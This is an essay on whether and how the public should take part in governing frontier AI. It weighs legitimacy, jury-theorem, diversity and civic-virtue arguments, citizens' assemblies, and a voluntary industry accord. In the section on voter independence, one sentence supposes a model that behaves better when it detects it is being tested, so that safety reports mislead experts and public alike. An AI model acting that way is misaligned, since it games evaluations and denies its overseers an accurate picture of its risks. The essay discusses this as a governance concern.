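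They also consider decision rules designed for moral uncertainty. One of these, maximising expected choiceworthiness, weights each moral view by the probability that it is correct. Suppose a developer gives an 80% chance to the view that buying meat is fine, in which case refusing to help does 1 unit of wrong, and a 20% chance to the view that buying meat is a serious wrong of 10 units. The expected wrong is 0.8 units from refusing and 2 from complying, so under this rule the assistant should refuse. But these are the developer's probabilities, and the user's may be quite different. The calculation can guide someone who already has the right to choose for the user, but it cannot show that the developer has that right.

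The argument is weaker on whether a democratic process can justify coercive power. Every process needs rules about who may vote, who may speak and how the votes count. Some people could reasonably reject those rules, and a vote on the rules would need rules as well. Leaving the decision to experts doesn't avoid this regress, because somebody has to decide who counts as an expert.

The other problem is more serious. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a minimum too thin to regulate anything. Nearly everyone would accept that a model must not help to attack hospitals, but they would disagree about how strong the evidence of danger must be before a company stops training. A halt rule is useless until that threshold is set. If a majority sets it, the minority has to live with a rule it did not accept, which is a difficulty for Badano's aim of decisions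 acceptable to every citizen. His best answer is that the losers can accept the procedure, and their equal part in it, while rejecting the result. Democracies treat people who lose votes on taxes this way, but it is a much weaker standard than agreement on the rule itself.

Experts might prevent the coercion by keeping several differently constrained systems on the market, so that every user has an alternative. This is a good solution for constraints on what an assistant will write or buy, and competition law might achieve it without an assembly. It works badly for dangerous capabilities, because if five developers have five different thresholds, the nurse's safety depends on the most reckless of them. Protecting her takes a common minimum, and a developer that refuses to accept one voluntarily will comply only if the state can compel it. Once the state does that, Badano's original argument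 applies without a theory of how chatbots coerce.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes a common constitution for models' values. Citizens would help draft it through assemblies, public hearings and online consultations, and developers would have to use it in training every frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction. He wants the values in these models to come from a political community rather than a company. But a user who disliked the public constitution could no longer switch to a model trained on another, so the proposal would create much of the coercion that public drafting is meant to justify. Steingrüber and Baum, who favour combining expert judgement with targeted public input, also want safeguards against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned. For everyday values, a choice of differently trained models probably protects users better than a share in writing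 the only permitted constitution.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the agreement is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it makes industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures. The accord is a hard case for any argument that starts from coercion, because it matters about as much to frontier AI governance as an agreement can without being law.

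Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. They will instead meet regularly to develop standards.

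The administration has since pressed the companies for dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee review its compliance by that date. It is too early to know how much these steps will change.

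The accord does not coerce the companies. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing. It places no requirements on users or bystanders either. On Badano's argument, then, the public had no claim to take part in writing the accord, but would have one if Congress passed the same text as a statute. A government could therefore avoid having to include the public by replacing laws with voluntary agreements, which is a strange result for a theory of what governments owe the people they govern.

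A strict defender of the argument could accept the result and say that the nurse's real complaint is that there is no law. That position is consistent, but it gives her no standing while the companies decide what counts as an adequate control, even though their decision may determine whether anyone catches a dangerous model in time.

A more convincing argument starts from what the president did. Trump signed as the holder of a public office, and members of his AI task force now discuss deadlines with the companies. Choosing a voluntary accord over binding legislation is a decision about how to use the public's authority, even if the decision is not to use it. Citizens own that authority in equal shares, so they have a claim to influence the decision. This goes beyond Badano, who is concerned with binding decisions, but it follows naturally from his premise about equal authority. It remains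 an open question whether electing a president already satisfies the claim.

The accord may also become law. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Congress is already considering audits. Lau and colleagues report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would also require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. If Congress adopts standards that the companies have worked out among themselves, citizens who join at that stage will find the tests and the auditors' methods already in place. The legitimacy argument therefore supports involving the public early in voluntary standards that are likely to become binding.

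Rost's test of domination is more useful for standards that stay voluntary. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The arrangement's stated aims include giving the public confidence in the technology, but none of its four layers lets an outsider challenge a threshold or reopen an audit. The nurse can object to this lack of recourse whether or not anyone has coerced her.

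### Whose say, when rules cross borders

Badano has the citizens of a single state in mind, but a model trained in California can help someone attack a hospital in Lagos. There are two common principles for deciding who should have a say in a rule that reaches this far. The subjected principle gives a say to everyone against whom a state can enforce the rule, while the affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the rule affects. Steingrüber and Baum usually speak of the people affected by an AI system's alignment. Badano's argument leads towards the subjected principle because it begins with coercion.

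Suppose Congress is deciding whether to adopt the halt rule. Under the subjected principle, Americans decide, and a nurse in Lagos has no say, although her hospital may be as exposed as any in Ohio. The United States could let its developers run risks that fall largely on foreigners without having to consider their interests. The affected principle would give the nurse a say because the decision could affect her.

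However, the affected principle is hard to apply, because who is affected depends partly on what Congress decides. If it adopts the rule, investors lose money and users wait longer for the model. If it does not, the people most affected will be the victims of future attacks, whom nobody can name in advance. The safe course is to include everyone who might be affected, which for frontier AI could mean nearly everyone alive. But a patient on a ventilator has more at stake than someone who might pay slightly more for translation software, so giving them equal votes seems unfair. Weighting votes by stake would require somebody to measure the stakes, and people would disagree about who that should be.

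The subjected principle, though it looks tidier, has trouble with indirect coercion. Lau and colleagues describe an American bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose updated version would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. An engineer in Shenzhen could then no longer rent the computing power she needs. Congress would be threatening the sellers and not her, but the Commission also threatened the provider and not the translator in Lyon who used it. If the translator is subject to the Commission's rule, the engineer seems to be subject to the American one, and under the principle she should have a say in American export law. A defender could count only those whom a law addresses directly, but that would exclude the translator as well as the engineer, and the translator was the clearest example of an ordinary citizen whom an AI rule coerces.

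We can resolve this by looking at the whole legal order instead of one rule at a time. The translator lives under European and French law all her life, in her work, her taxes and her children's schooling, and she cannot easily leave. American law affects the engineer in only one respect. Badano's remark that people have no real choice but to live under political power fits a whole legal order much better than a single regulation. On this reading, the translator has a claim to an equal share in making the rules. The engineer and the nurse in Lagos have a weaker claim, perhaps to a hearing and to reasons that take their interests seriously.

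A global citizens' assembly like the one Landemore and Tang propose could provide that hearing. As long as no one can enforce its recommendations, it coerces nobody and does not need the justification that Badano demands of a state. It would need a stronger justification if it gained the power to cut countries off from advanced chips. A country that depended on those chips might have little choice but to comply, and its people could then ask for an equal share in the assembly's decisions, which a few seats filled by lottery may not give them.

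## The cases from better decisions and better citizens

Under the legitimacy argument, the owner of the small software firm should have a share in making the halt rule even if she uses it badly. Badano has two other justifications. The epistemic argument depends on whether people use their share well, and the civic-virtue argument depends on how having a share affects them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

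The best-known version of the epistemic argument rests on a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group chooses between two options by majority vote and one option is correct whatever the group decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) adds that all voters must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their votes must be independent, so that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. Under these conditions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

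If 101 voters are each independently right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time. On average 55.55 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs 51, so the group is wrong only when the count falls about one standard deviation or more below its average. If each voter is right with probability 0.45, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

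| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right with probability 0.55 | Majority right, if each voter is right with probability 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The theorem applies to experts too, as Steingrüber and Baum point out. If five independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. Matching them would take about 245 voters who are each right 55% of the time, far more people than sit in a typical assembly.

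Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose all 101 voters rely on the same safety report, which has a two in three chance of being sound. Each voter is right with probability 0.65 if the report is sound and 0.35 if it is misleading. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 67% of the time, because it is almost always wrong when the report is misleading. Adding a million voters would not raise that figure. This could easily happen with frontier AI, since a model that behaves better when it detects a test will make the report misleading for everyone who reads it, including experts.

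Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for such shared influences, and concluded that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". In the example, 11 voters would be correct about 62% of the time, so adding voters still helps a little, though less than a better test would.

Members of a citizens' assembly also talk to each other and hear the same witnesses, which makes their votes more alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation should still improve decisions in most cases, because each member has more information. But it can spread misleading evidence, or the views of a confident member who is wrong.

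### Knowledge spread through society

Condorcet's voters all answer the same question, and the group gains from their numbers. Another version of the epistemic argument goes back to the American philosopher John Dewey and starts from what different people know. Elizabeth Anderson defends it in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). She thinks Dewey's model explains three features of democracy better than Condorcet's theorem does: the variety of participants, how discussion and voting work together, and the feedback officials get from elections and protests.

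Suppose a school district plans to give every pupil an AI tutor. A teacher has noticed pupils who use one handing in fluent essays they cannot explain. A parent knows her son, who never dared to ask questions in class, now asks the tutor dozens at home. A pupil knows which settings make the tutor give the answer outright. None of them could write the district's policy alone, but together they can tell officials to keep the tutor for homework questions, switch off those settings and have pupils explain their essays aloud. If the policy fails, they will be the first to notice, and they can press the district to change it.

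This argument depends on reaching the people who have the relevant knowledge, and a lottery may miss them. If one adult in fifty teaches, an assembly of ninety has about an 84% chance of including at least one teacher. If one adult in five hundred maintains hospital computers, the chance of including at least one is only about 16%. A lottery is good at finding common experience, but officials who need rare knowledge should seek out the people who have it.

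### Badano's two objections

Badano's first objection to the epistemic argument also rests on the range of "correct-enough" answers, which helped the legitimacy argument. His example is informed consent in genomics, including whether some statistical research should be exempt from asking donors' permission and when donors may withdraw it. If no policy in the range is the correct one until a fair procedure selects it, there is no correct answer for voters to have a 0.55 chance of finding, and Condorcet's theorem does not apply.

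The same is true of a choice between halting training when one in ten break-in attempts succeeds and halting when one in four does. But a rule that halts training only after a model has broken into every hospital in the country falls outside the acceptable range, and a procedure can be better or worse at avoiding such mistakes. The theorem's supporters can also grade options by how good they are instead of sorting them into right and wrong, as long as the grades do not depend on the procedure. Badano's objection therefore defeats the epistemic argument only for choices within the acceptable range, and participation could still help keep a rule inside that range.

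His other objection is that laypeople lack the competence. He doubts that they are right more than half the time about the scientific prospects of genomic research, or that society at large holds the relevant knowledge. He allows a possible exception for cases like that of farmers near a malfunctioning nuclear plant, who can directly observe much of what environmental scientists study because they live in the place that is changing. Nobody has that kind of everyday access to the human genome. Frontier AI raises some questions that laypeople can inform from everyday experience and others that they can't.

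### Two questions about AI

Whether a new model raises the risk of a serious cyberattack has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, so Badano's first objection does not apply, but the second applies fully. Most people have never seen an attack on a network or a test of a model's ability to carry one out. If they guess, each is right half the time, and adding more people does not make the majority more likely to be right. If they share a misconception, such as that a chatbot that refuses to discuss hacking must be incapable of it, they may do worse than chance, and a larger group is then more likely to choose the wrong answer.

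Part of the answer does lie outside the model. A hospital technician may know that the machines on her ward run software that its maker stopped updating years ago. But a lottery will probably miss people like her. On this question, the epistemic argument supports interviewing them but gives little support to asking a random sample.

A model's effects on a school or workplace are much more like the farmers' case. Teachers, pupils and office workers see them every day, and the engineers who built the model usually don't. Some versions of the jury theorem suit this situation because they assume each voter judges only what is good for himself or herself. If people are fairly good at that, a majority vote will show what is good for most of them, but not how much each has at stake. If an AI tutor saved sixty teachers ten minutes a day but caused the pupils of forty others to stop learning to write,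 the vote would still favour the tutor.

People can also misread their own experience. A teacher can see that her class writes badly this year, but she would need to compare it with similar classes to find out how it would have written without the tutor. Experience is more useful for discovering effects that nobody thought to measure than for establishing their cause or size. People also gain this experience only after a model is released, so the argument from distributed knowledge supports regular participation after release more than a single assembly beforehand.

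### Landemore's reply from diversity

Landemore would reply that Badano makes too much of individual competence. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2012) argues that a group's success often depends more on its cognitive diversity than on how able each member is. Cognitive diversity means how differently the members represent a problem, look for solutions and make predictions. She relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual ones, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place.

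In her illustration, three members of the French parliament choose a city for a pilot scheme. One suggests Marseille, which deserves 7 points out of 10. Another proposes Paris, worth 8, and the first agrees that it is better. The third objects that Paris is expensive and a medium-sized city would do, and suggests Grenoble, worth 9. That prompts the first to mention Caen, worth 10. The first member already knew about Caen but might never have thought of it without the others, and three people who thought exactly as he did might have stayed with Marseille.

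Landemore gives four conditions for the theorem:

1. The problem is difficult enough to need a group.
2. Everyone is reasonably able, so that nobody gets stuck on a very bad solution.
3. People get stuck on different solutions, and the only one they would all settle for is the best.
4. The group has more than a handful of members and comes from a large population.

The model also assumes an "oracle", a way to tell accurately and easily how good any proposal is. The politicians have one, since each recognises a better city on hearing its name, but people arguing about the halt rule do not. The owner of the software firm worries about costs and a nurse worries about her hospital, so there may be no threshold that both would recognise as best, however long they talk. The second condition also makes competence matter again, because people with no idea how an attack works may have no reasonable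 solution to offer.

The theorem fits some other AI problems better. Suppose a hospital has to work without computers for a week while technicians repair a flaw that a new model has exposed. Nurses, porters and pharmacists will think of different ways to manage, and they can tell fairly quickly which would work on a ward. Even then, the theorem would not apply if the choice were a simple yes or no. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) proves that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options, and an assembly often has only two when it votes.

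*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects both the theorem and Landemore's use of it, and offers a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity. A more sympathetic critique, *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, replaces the oracle with the assumption that each additional person who thinks in the same way contributes less. On this model, a lottery makes better use of diversity than elections or rule by experts, but diversity alone cannot show that democratic deliberation beats every undemocratic alternative. For example, a regulator could also get diversity by appointing experts from very different backgrounds.

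Landemore described her 2012 argument as purely a priori. More recently, she has cited a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a model on principles drawn from about 1,000 Americans. In some areas, that model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. She takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model. The result is encouraging for questions of fairness, where ordinary people may notice what a small team overlooks, but it is little evidence of whether they can judge cyber risk.

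### Whether the epistemic and legitimacy arguments clash

Badano is suspicious of anyone who uses both his argument and the epistemic one, because people who make the epistemic argument value a procedure for the decisions it leads to, while he thinks a decision gets its value from how it was made.

A criminal trial combines the two without contradiction. We hold trials instead of rolling dice because trials are more likely to convict the guilty and free the innocent. But a prison governor must release a defendant whom the court acquits, even if he is sure she did it, because a proper trial is itself a reason to accept the verdict.

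The philosopher David Estlund takes a similar view of democracy. He thinks a democratic law can bind people who consider it mistaken, partly because the procedure behind it tends to make better decisions than chance would. Fairness alone is not enough. Tossing a coin to choose between the owner's rule and the nurse's would give both women equal influence, because neither would have any, but the owner would have little reason to respect the result.

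Estlund does not base this claim on Condorcet's theorem, which he considers too shaky. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, calls Estlund's claim modest and makes a stronger one, that democracy does better than any form of rule by the few. She concedes that if citizens share wrong views, majority rule will amplify the mistake, though she thinks a free society that encourages dissent is unlikely to suffer the worst cases.

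Even Estlund's modest standard would affect AI rules. Suppose 101 people all believe the same misleading advertisement, and each has a 45% chance of judging correctly whether a model is dangerous. Their majority will be right only 16% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. On Estlund's view, the owner would have only a weak duty to obey the result, even if everyone had an equal vote. Anyone who accepts his view must therefore care about the quality of the evidence participants hear as well as who takes part.

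The two arguments lead to different conclusions about how much each person's vote should count. When independent voters choose between two options that are equally likely at the outset to be correct, the group is most accurate if each vote is weighted by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's chance of being right. An expert who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and a layperson who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20, so the expert's vote counts about seven times as much. Someone who is right 45% of the time gets −0.20, so her vote counts for the side she opposed. Anyone who believes that citizens hold authority in equal shares would have to reject this weighting.

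According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund answers that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is more competent, so people with less power could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. This argument is persuasive when deciding how much risk hospitals should bear, but less so when deciding whether a test log shows a successful break-in, because engineers can check each other's answers and build up a record.

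*Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* raises a different objection to Estlund. If correctness matters so much, people who still disagree after a vote seem to be mistaken. If the owner believed that her fellow citizens met Condorcet's conditions, she would have to conclude after losing the vote that she was probably wrong. Yet her continued opposition might reveal a cost that nobody has understood. An AI rule needs some way for people who lose the vote to reopen the question, and this is easier to justify on Anderson's view that protest is a source of information.

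### Better citizens

According to the civic-virtue argument, which Badano traces to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, public discussion is valuable because it gives people knowledge, independence and political energy. On this view, society should create as many opportunities for discussion, on as many subjects, as it can.

Badano does not dispute that participation has these effects, but he objects that a state which uses them to justify its policies fails to show equal respect to citizens who do not consider them virtues. A devout woman, for example, may reasonably think it better to follow her priest or scriptures than to question everything. He adds that the argument gives participants no claim to influence policy, since the discussion benefits them whether or not anyone acts on it. A government could hold an assembly on AI, discard the recommendations and still give participants these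 benefits.

A defender can answer the point about respect by asking citizens only to listen to opponents and check claims before they vote, as people who make rules together need to do. The devout woman can do both and still defer to her priest in matters of faith, and she can also decline to take part. A state that encourages these habits need not take a view on how she should live, because the habits are part of shared government. But on this narrower argument, the habits matter because they help citizens govern together, which presupposes that citizens should have a part in governing. The argument also doesn't show that they should practise on frontier AI, when a dispute over a local bus route would do just as well.

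## The objection that elected government is enough

Citizens already have a part in making the halt rule, because they elect the legislature that would pass it. Every adult has a vote, whereas a lottery leaves almost everyone out, and if the rule turns out badly, voters can remove the people who made it. Legislators also have to weigh AI against other priorities. A citizens' assembly can recommend two hundred more inspectors without saying which hospitals will lose nurses to pay for them, but legislators have to choose when they vote on the budget. AI also figures in elections, as the November exit poll in the United States showed. On this view, people who want different AI rules should persuade other voters, as people who want different taxes do.

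### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has made one of the most prominent arguments of this kind. It is easy to misread because people use "democratising AI" to mean several things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four: letting more people use AI, letting more people help to develop it, sharing out its profits, and giving more people influence over its governance. A company that lets anyone download its model widens use and development, but it doesn't give those people a say in how dangerous its next model is allowed to be.

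Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, is concerned with governance. He opposes the demand that more people take a larger part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. As Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) explain in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, he takes this as a demand for new forms of democratic governance, in addition to those that states already have. He makes five objections:

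1. The demand has weak grounds, because AI does not call for the kind of legitimation that participation is supposed to provide.
2. Participation is redundant, because it overlaps with existing institutions.
3. It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

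*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out Himmelreich's argument that the grounds for public participation in AI are weak. Participation takes money and time and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a system of cooperation could provide one, but Himmelreich thinks that AI systems add none of these. Software that helps a judge decide on bail is part of a coercive institution, but the court was already coercive without it. He attributes the pervasive effects to the structure of society, not to the AI systems used within it.

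Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, since hospitals, banks and courts now rely on it. Calling this coercion stretches the word about as far as saying that the state coerces the nurse by leaving a developer alone. They are more persuasive on pervasive effects. A developer that builds a lending model has to decide what counts as treating applicants fairly, and who gets a loan depends on the definition it chooses, so it cannot attribute the results entirely to society.

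This dispute matters less for frontier AI rules than it might seem. The halt rule is coercive whatever one thinks of AI systems, so something must make it legitimate. Himmelreich can accept this and reply that the legislature already does. His case against an assembly on the halt rule therefore depends mainly on the claim that it would be redundant and costly.

A citizens' assembly takes a lot of time. By the OECD's averages, it requires 90 people for 19 days each, or 1,710 days in all, roughly what eight full-time inspectors work in a year. The burden is also uneven, because a retired lawyer can spare 19 days more easily than a nurse who works nights and has small children. The nurse has to give up more to attend, or else stay away. Organisers can pay members and provide childcare, but that adds to the expense.

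Himmelreich also worries that a majority may accept harm to a minority. For example, if a benefits system wrongly rejects one claimant in fifty, the other forty-nine may vote to keep it because it is fast. Ting-an Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, points out that he is mostly thinking of elections and vote counting, so the worry applies less to small groups that deliberate. It is also a problem for the view that elected government is enough, because legislatures decide by majority too.

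Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than they are now. For the halt rule, that might mean requiring a regulator to publish its reasons and giving a parliamentary committee access to the test results.

Wielinga and Buijsman argue that developers must listen to the people whose lives their systems will affect in order to treat them as equals. Elected government does not fully meet this requirement, because an election every few years gives nobody a hearing on a particular system. But the argument is much stronger for hearing the nurse and the owner of the software firm, who have something at stake, than for hearing ninety people chosen by lottery.

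### Lafont's objection to assemblies

The philosopher Cristina Lafont wants citizens to take a larger part in politics, and she still opposes giving citizens' assemblies the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that such an assembly would bypass the public instead of involving it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can see the laws they live under as their own.
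2. They can leave decisions to others and still govern themselves, as long as they keep some control over those others.
3. People outside an assembly did not choose its members and cannot remove them.
4. They have not gone through the discussions that changed the members' minds, so they cannot tell whether they would have changed their own.
5. If the assembly's recommendations automatically became law, everyone outside it would have to defer blindly.
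6. Blind deference is incompatible with self-government, so an assembly should not have that power.

Lafont argues that even if an assembly's members are ordinary people, the public can't trust them to decide as it would, because in a divided society nobody knows which members to identify with. Suppose an assembly votes 54 to 36 to halt training when a model succeeds in one break-in attempt out of ten, rather than at a looser threshold. The software firm's owner may have more in common with the 36. If so, the fact that the members were ordinary people gives her no reason to accept the result.

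Deliberation makes the problem worse. A random sample resembles the public when it first meets, but if many members change their opinions over the following eleven months, the recommendation no longer reflects what the public thinks. If none do, a survey would have given the same answer for much less money.

A citizens' assembly's vote may reflect what the public would think if everyone had heard the evidence, but ninety people are a small sample. When 54 of them support a rule, the usual margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so support in a fully informed public could be anywhere between about 50% and 70%. The real uncertainty is greater, because members influence one another and a second assembly might hear different witnesses. A narrow vote is therefore very weak evidence of what everyone else would have decided.

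### Landemore's defence of lotteries

In *Open Democracy*, Landemore argues that elections are only one way to choose democratic representatives. Everyone has an equal vote, but candidates with money, connections and confidence are far more likely to win office. Choosing them by lottery gives a nurse the same chance of a seat as the head of an AI company.

This is a good argument about who gets to hold power, but Lafont's question is about the people who don't. In a country with 50 million adults, even a hundred assemblies of ninety people every year would give each adult only about a 1% chance of serving over sixty years.

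Landemore argues that although nobody chooses the assembly's members, citizens can authorise the lottery that selects them, for instance by voting to set up the assembly. The public similarly accepts verdicts from jurors it did not pick. But a jury applies a law that somebody else made to one defendant, while an assembly with the power to decide would make the law for everyone. Voters who approved the lottery in 2027 would also have no control over what an assembly decided in 2029.

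She has a stronger case when she doubts that elections give voters much control either. A legislator may vote on hundreds of matters in a term, and the nurse has only one vote to judge them all. If the candidate she agrees with on AI wants to close her hospital, she will probably vote for the other one. Still, a legislator who wants to keep her seat has some reason to think about how nurses will vote at the next election. Assembly members lack that reason because they don't stand for re-election.

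Giving the public the final decision would answer Lafont's objection. In Ireland's referendum on abortion, every voter could consider the assembly's recommendation and reject it. A referendum works for large questions that rarely come up, such as whether developers should ever have to stop training, but a country could not hold one each time a regulator revises a test.

Landemore herself treats the tension between deliberation and mass participation as a core problem, and asks whether AI could bring good deliberation to very large numbers of people. If millions could take part, far fewer people would be left out and Lafont's objection would be weaker, but for now this is mostly a hope.

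Lafont does see a use for assemblies that cannot make binding decisions. They can challenge a decision the legislature has made, or warn the public about a problem it has not noticed, so long as the public then debates the issue itself. This suits frontier AI quite well. Ninety people who have spent weeks on cyber risk could explain to the public what worried them and why, and the public could judge their reasons instead of relying on trust. Landemore and Tang's global assembly would pass Lafont's test in this role, but not if governments promised to adopt whatever it recommended, because nobody outside it could hold it to account.

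### When participation is a token

Nobody has to defer to an assembly that only advises, but that means the people it advises can ignore it. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder, which Maas and Moreno Inglés use to judge participation in AI. On the lowest rungs, those in power educate or manipulate citizens into supporting what they have already decided. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein calls tokenism, they ask for citizens' views but give them little weight. Citizens share the power to decide, or hold it outright, only on the top rungs.

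For Arnstein, an assembly is a token if its recommendations have no force, while Lafont objects that binding recommendations would require everyone outside the assembly to defer blindly. The best way to meet both objections is probably to give the assembly power over what the legislature must discuss. A law could require legislators to debate each recommendation and hold a recorded vote on it within six months. Legislators would still make the decisions, but those who rejected the assembly's advice would have to do so in public and defend their votes at the next election.

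A developer that convenes its own panel is under no such pressure. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, argue that participation can improve AI and strengthen communities, but that activities run by private actors cannot replace democratic politics and should not try to. Six of the seven worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, so the criticism comes largely from inside the industry. In a democracy, they argue, citizens have rights, can hold decision-makers to account, and are the ultimate source of authority. Members of a company's panel have only as much influence as the company allows, and it can stop inviting them.

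Birhane and colleagues also worry about co-option, the use of people's participation to serve someone else's purposes. Their oldest example is British rule in Africa in the 1920s, when colonial governments enforced their rules through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement. In a modern example, more than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries organised themselves to improve machine translation for African languages. They chose their own roles, voted on their agendas and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 languages. A large company could still use the results to improve its own products, and the speakers of those languages might get little in return.

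In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies because they did not want outsiders to shape the future of the language. Maas and Moreno Inglés likewise think that people have real control only if they can refuse a system altogether, an option that organisers of participation in AI design often do not offer.

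The volunteers and the Māori speakers had something that companies wanted, but a panel on danger thresholds would have much less to bargain with. A developer could ask the panel to choose between two thresholds that both suited the company, then cite its answer when a legislator proposed a stricter law. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports similar weaknesses in AI companies' public-input exercises. The company sets the agenda, the result does not bind it, and some exercises have screened out people who know little about AI. DemNext promotes public deliberation, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate these faults.

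### Organised publics instead of assemblies

The strangers in a mini-public go home after a few months and can do little if a government ignores their report. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues for more durable groups, such as political parties, social movements and civic associations. Its main criticism of mini-publics is that they treat politics as a calm discussion among people with no particular interests, when real politics is a contest between groups that want different things. Members of lasting groups expect to deal with their opponents again, so they have a reason to compromise, and to accept a loss if they might win next time.

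One of the essay's examples is David Robinson's study of an algorithm that decides which American patients are offered a donated kidney. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to include patients and donors' families, who had other ideas about what was fair. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and organisations, and 500 childcare centres. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some of its members were furious and others approved. The coalition stayed together because its leaders had spent years negotiating with each other, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-seat majority.

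Both examples support the view that elected government can be enough, provided voters organise between elections. If the nurse's union made safe hospital networks a condition of its support, it could press for the halt rule this year and defend it for the next ten years, long after an assembly had disbanded.

But kidney patients knew they were affected, while most people who will suffer from a future cyberattack don't yet know it. Developers have the most to gain or lose from AI rules today, and they are already well organised. Ten years is also a very long time in AI, although an existing union could act much sooner. The essay concedes that lasting groups can do harm, as some did when they helped the Nazis to power in Germany, and that citizens' juries can play an important subsidiary role. An assembly might be most useful to people who have common interests but no organisation yet.

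### Where voters lose control

Legislatures often delegate the details of rules to people voters did not elect, whereas the case for elected government assumes that elected officials make the rules themselves. Suppose Congress requires a halt when a model shows "a serious ability" to break into networks. An agency would have to decide what counts as serious, and it may adopt a test from a standards committee many of whose engineers work for developers. A voter who objects to the threshold would have to help elect legislators willing to overrule the agency on a point most of them had never heard of.

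This is mostly an argument for a better legislature. Legislators could write the threshold into law, review the agency's choice every year, and hire staff who understand the tests. That would be in the spirit of Himmelreich's own proposal. Randomly selected citizens could help decide how much risk is acceptable. A citizens' jury would probably be enough for that, if the agency had to respond to the jury's report.

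Lobbying is a stronger reason to hold an assembly. Lin cites research finding that American policy responds to industry and the highest earners but not to the working and middle classes. Open consultations do not correct this, because they favour established organisations. A lottery brings in people like the nurse, whom lobbyists cannot spend years cultivating beforehand.

Donors can still try to influence which question the assembly gets, which experts it hears and what legislators do with the answer. Limits on political donations look like the better remedy because they would reduce the problem for every subject, not only AI, but a legislature that depends on donors is unlikely to pass them. It has just as little reason to give an assembly real power. It might agree to an assembly that only advises, because that commits it to little. Such an assembly could at least make it embarrassing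 for legislators to side with the donors.

Some of the rules that developers write for themselves never reach a legislature. Himmelreich's charge of redundancy is weakest for these rules, because public participation would have little to duplicate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) examines the power of organisations that use automated systems to make decisions about people's jobs, loans and liberty. It argues that this kind of private power must also be made legitimate, although the right method depends on the type of power and on each method's drawbacks.

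Legislatures should set danger thresholds by law. If no rule protects the nurse's hospital, her legislators should write one. A panel that the developer convenes is a poor substitute because the developer can overrule it. An assembly could help by drawing attention to the missing rule, as Lafont suggests, but only the legislature can enact it.

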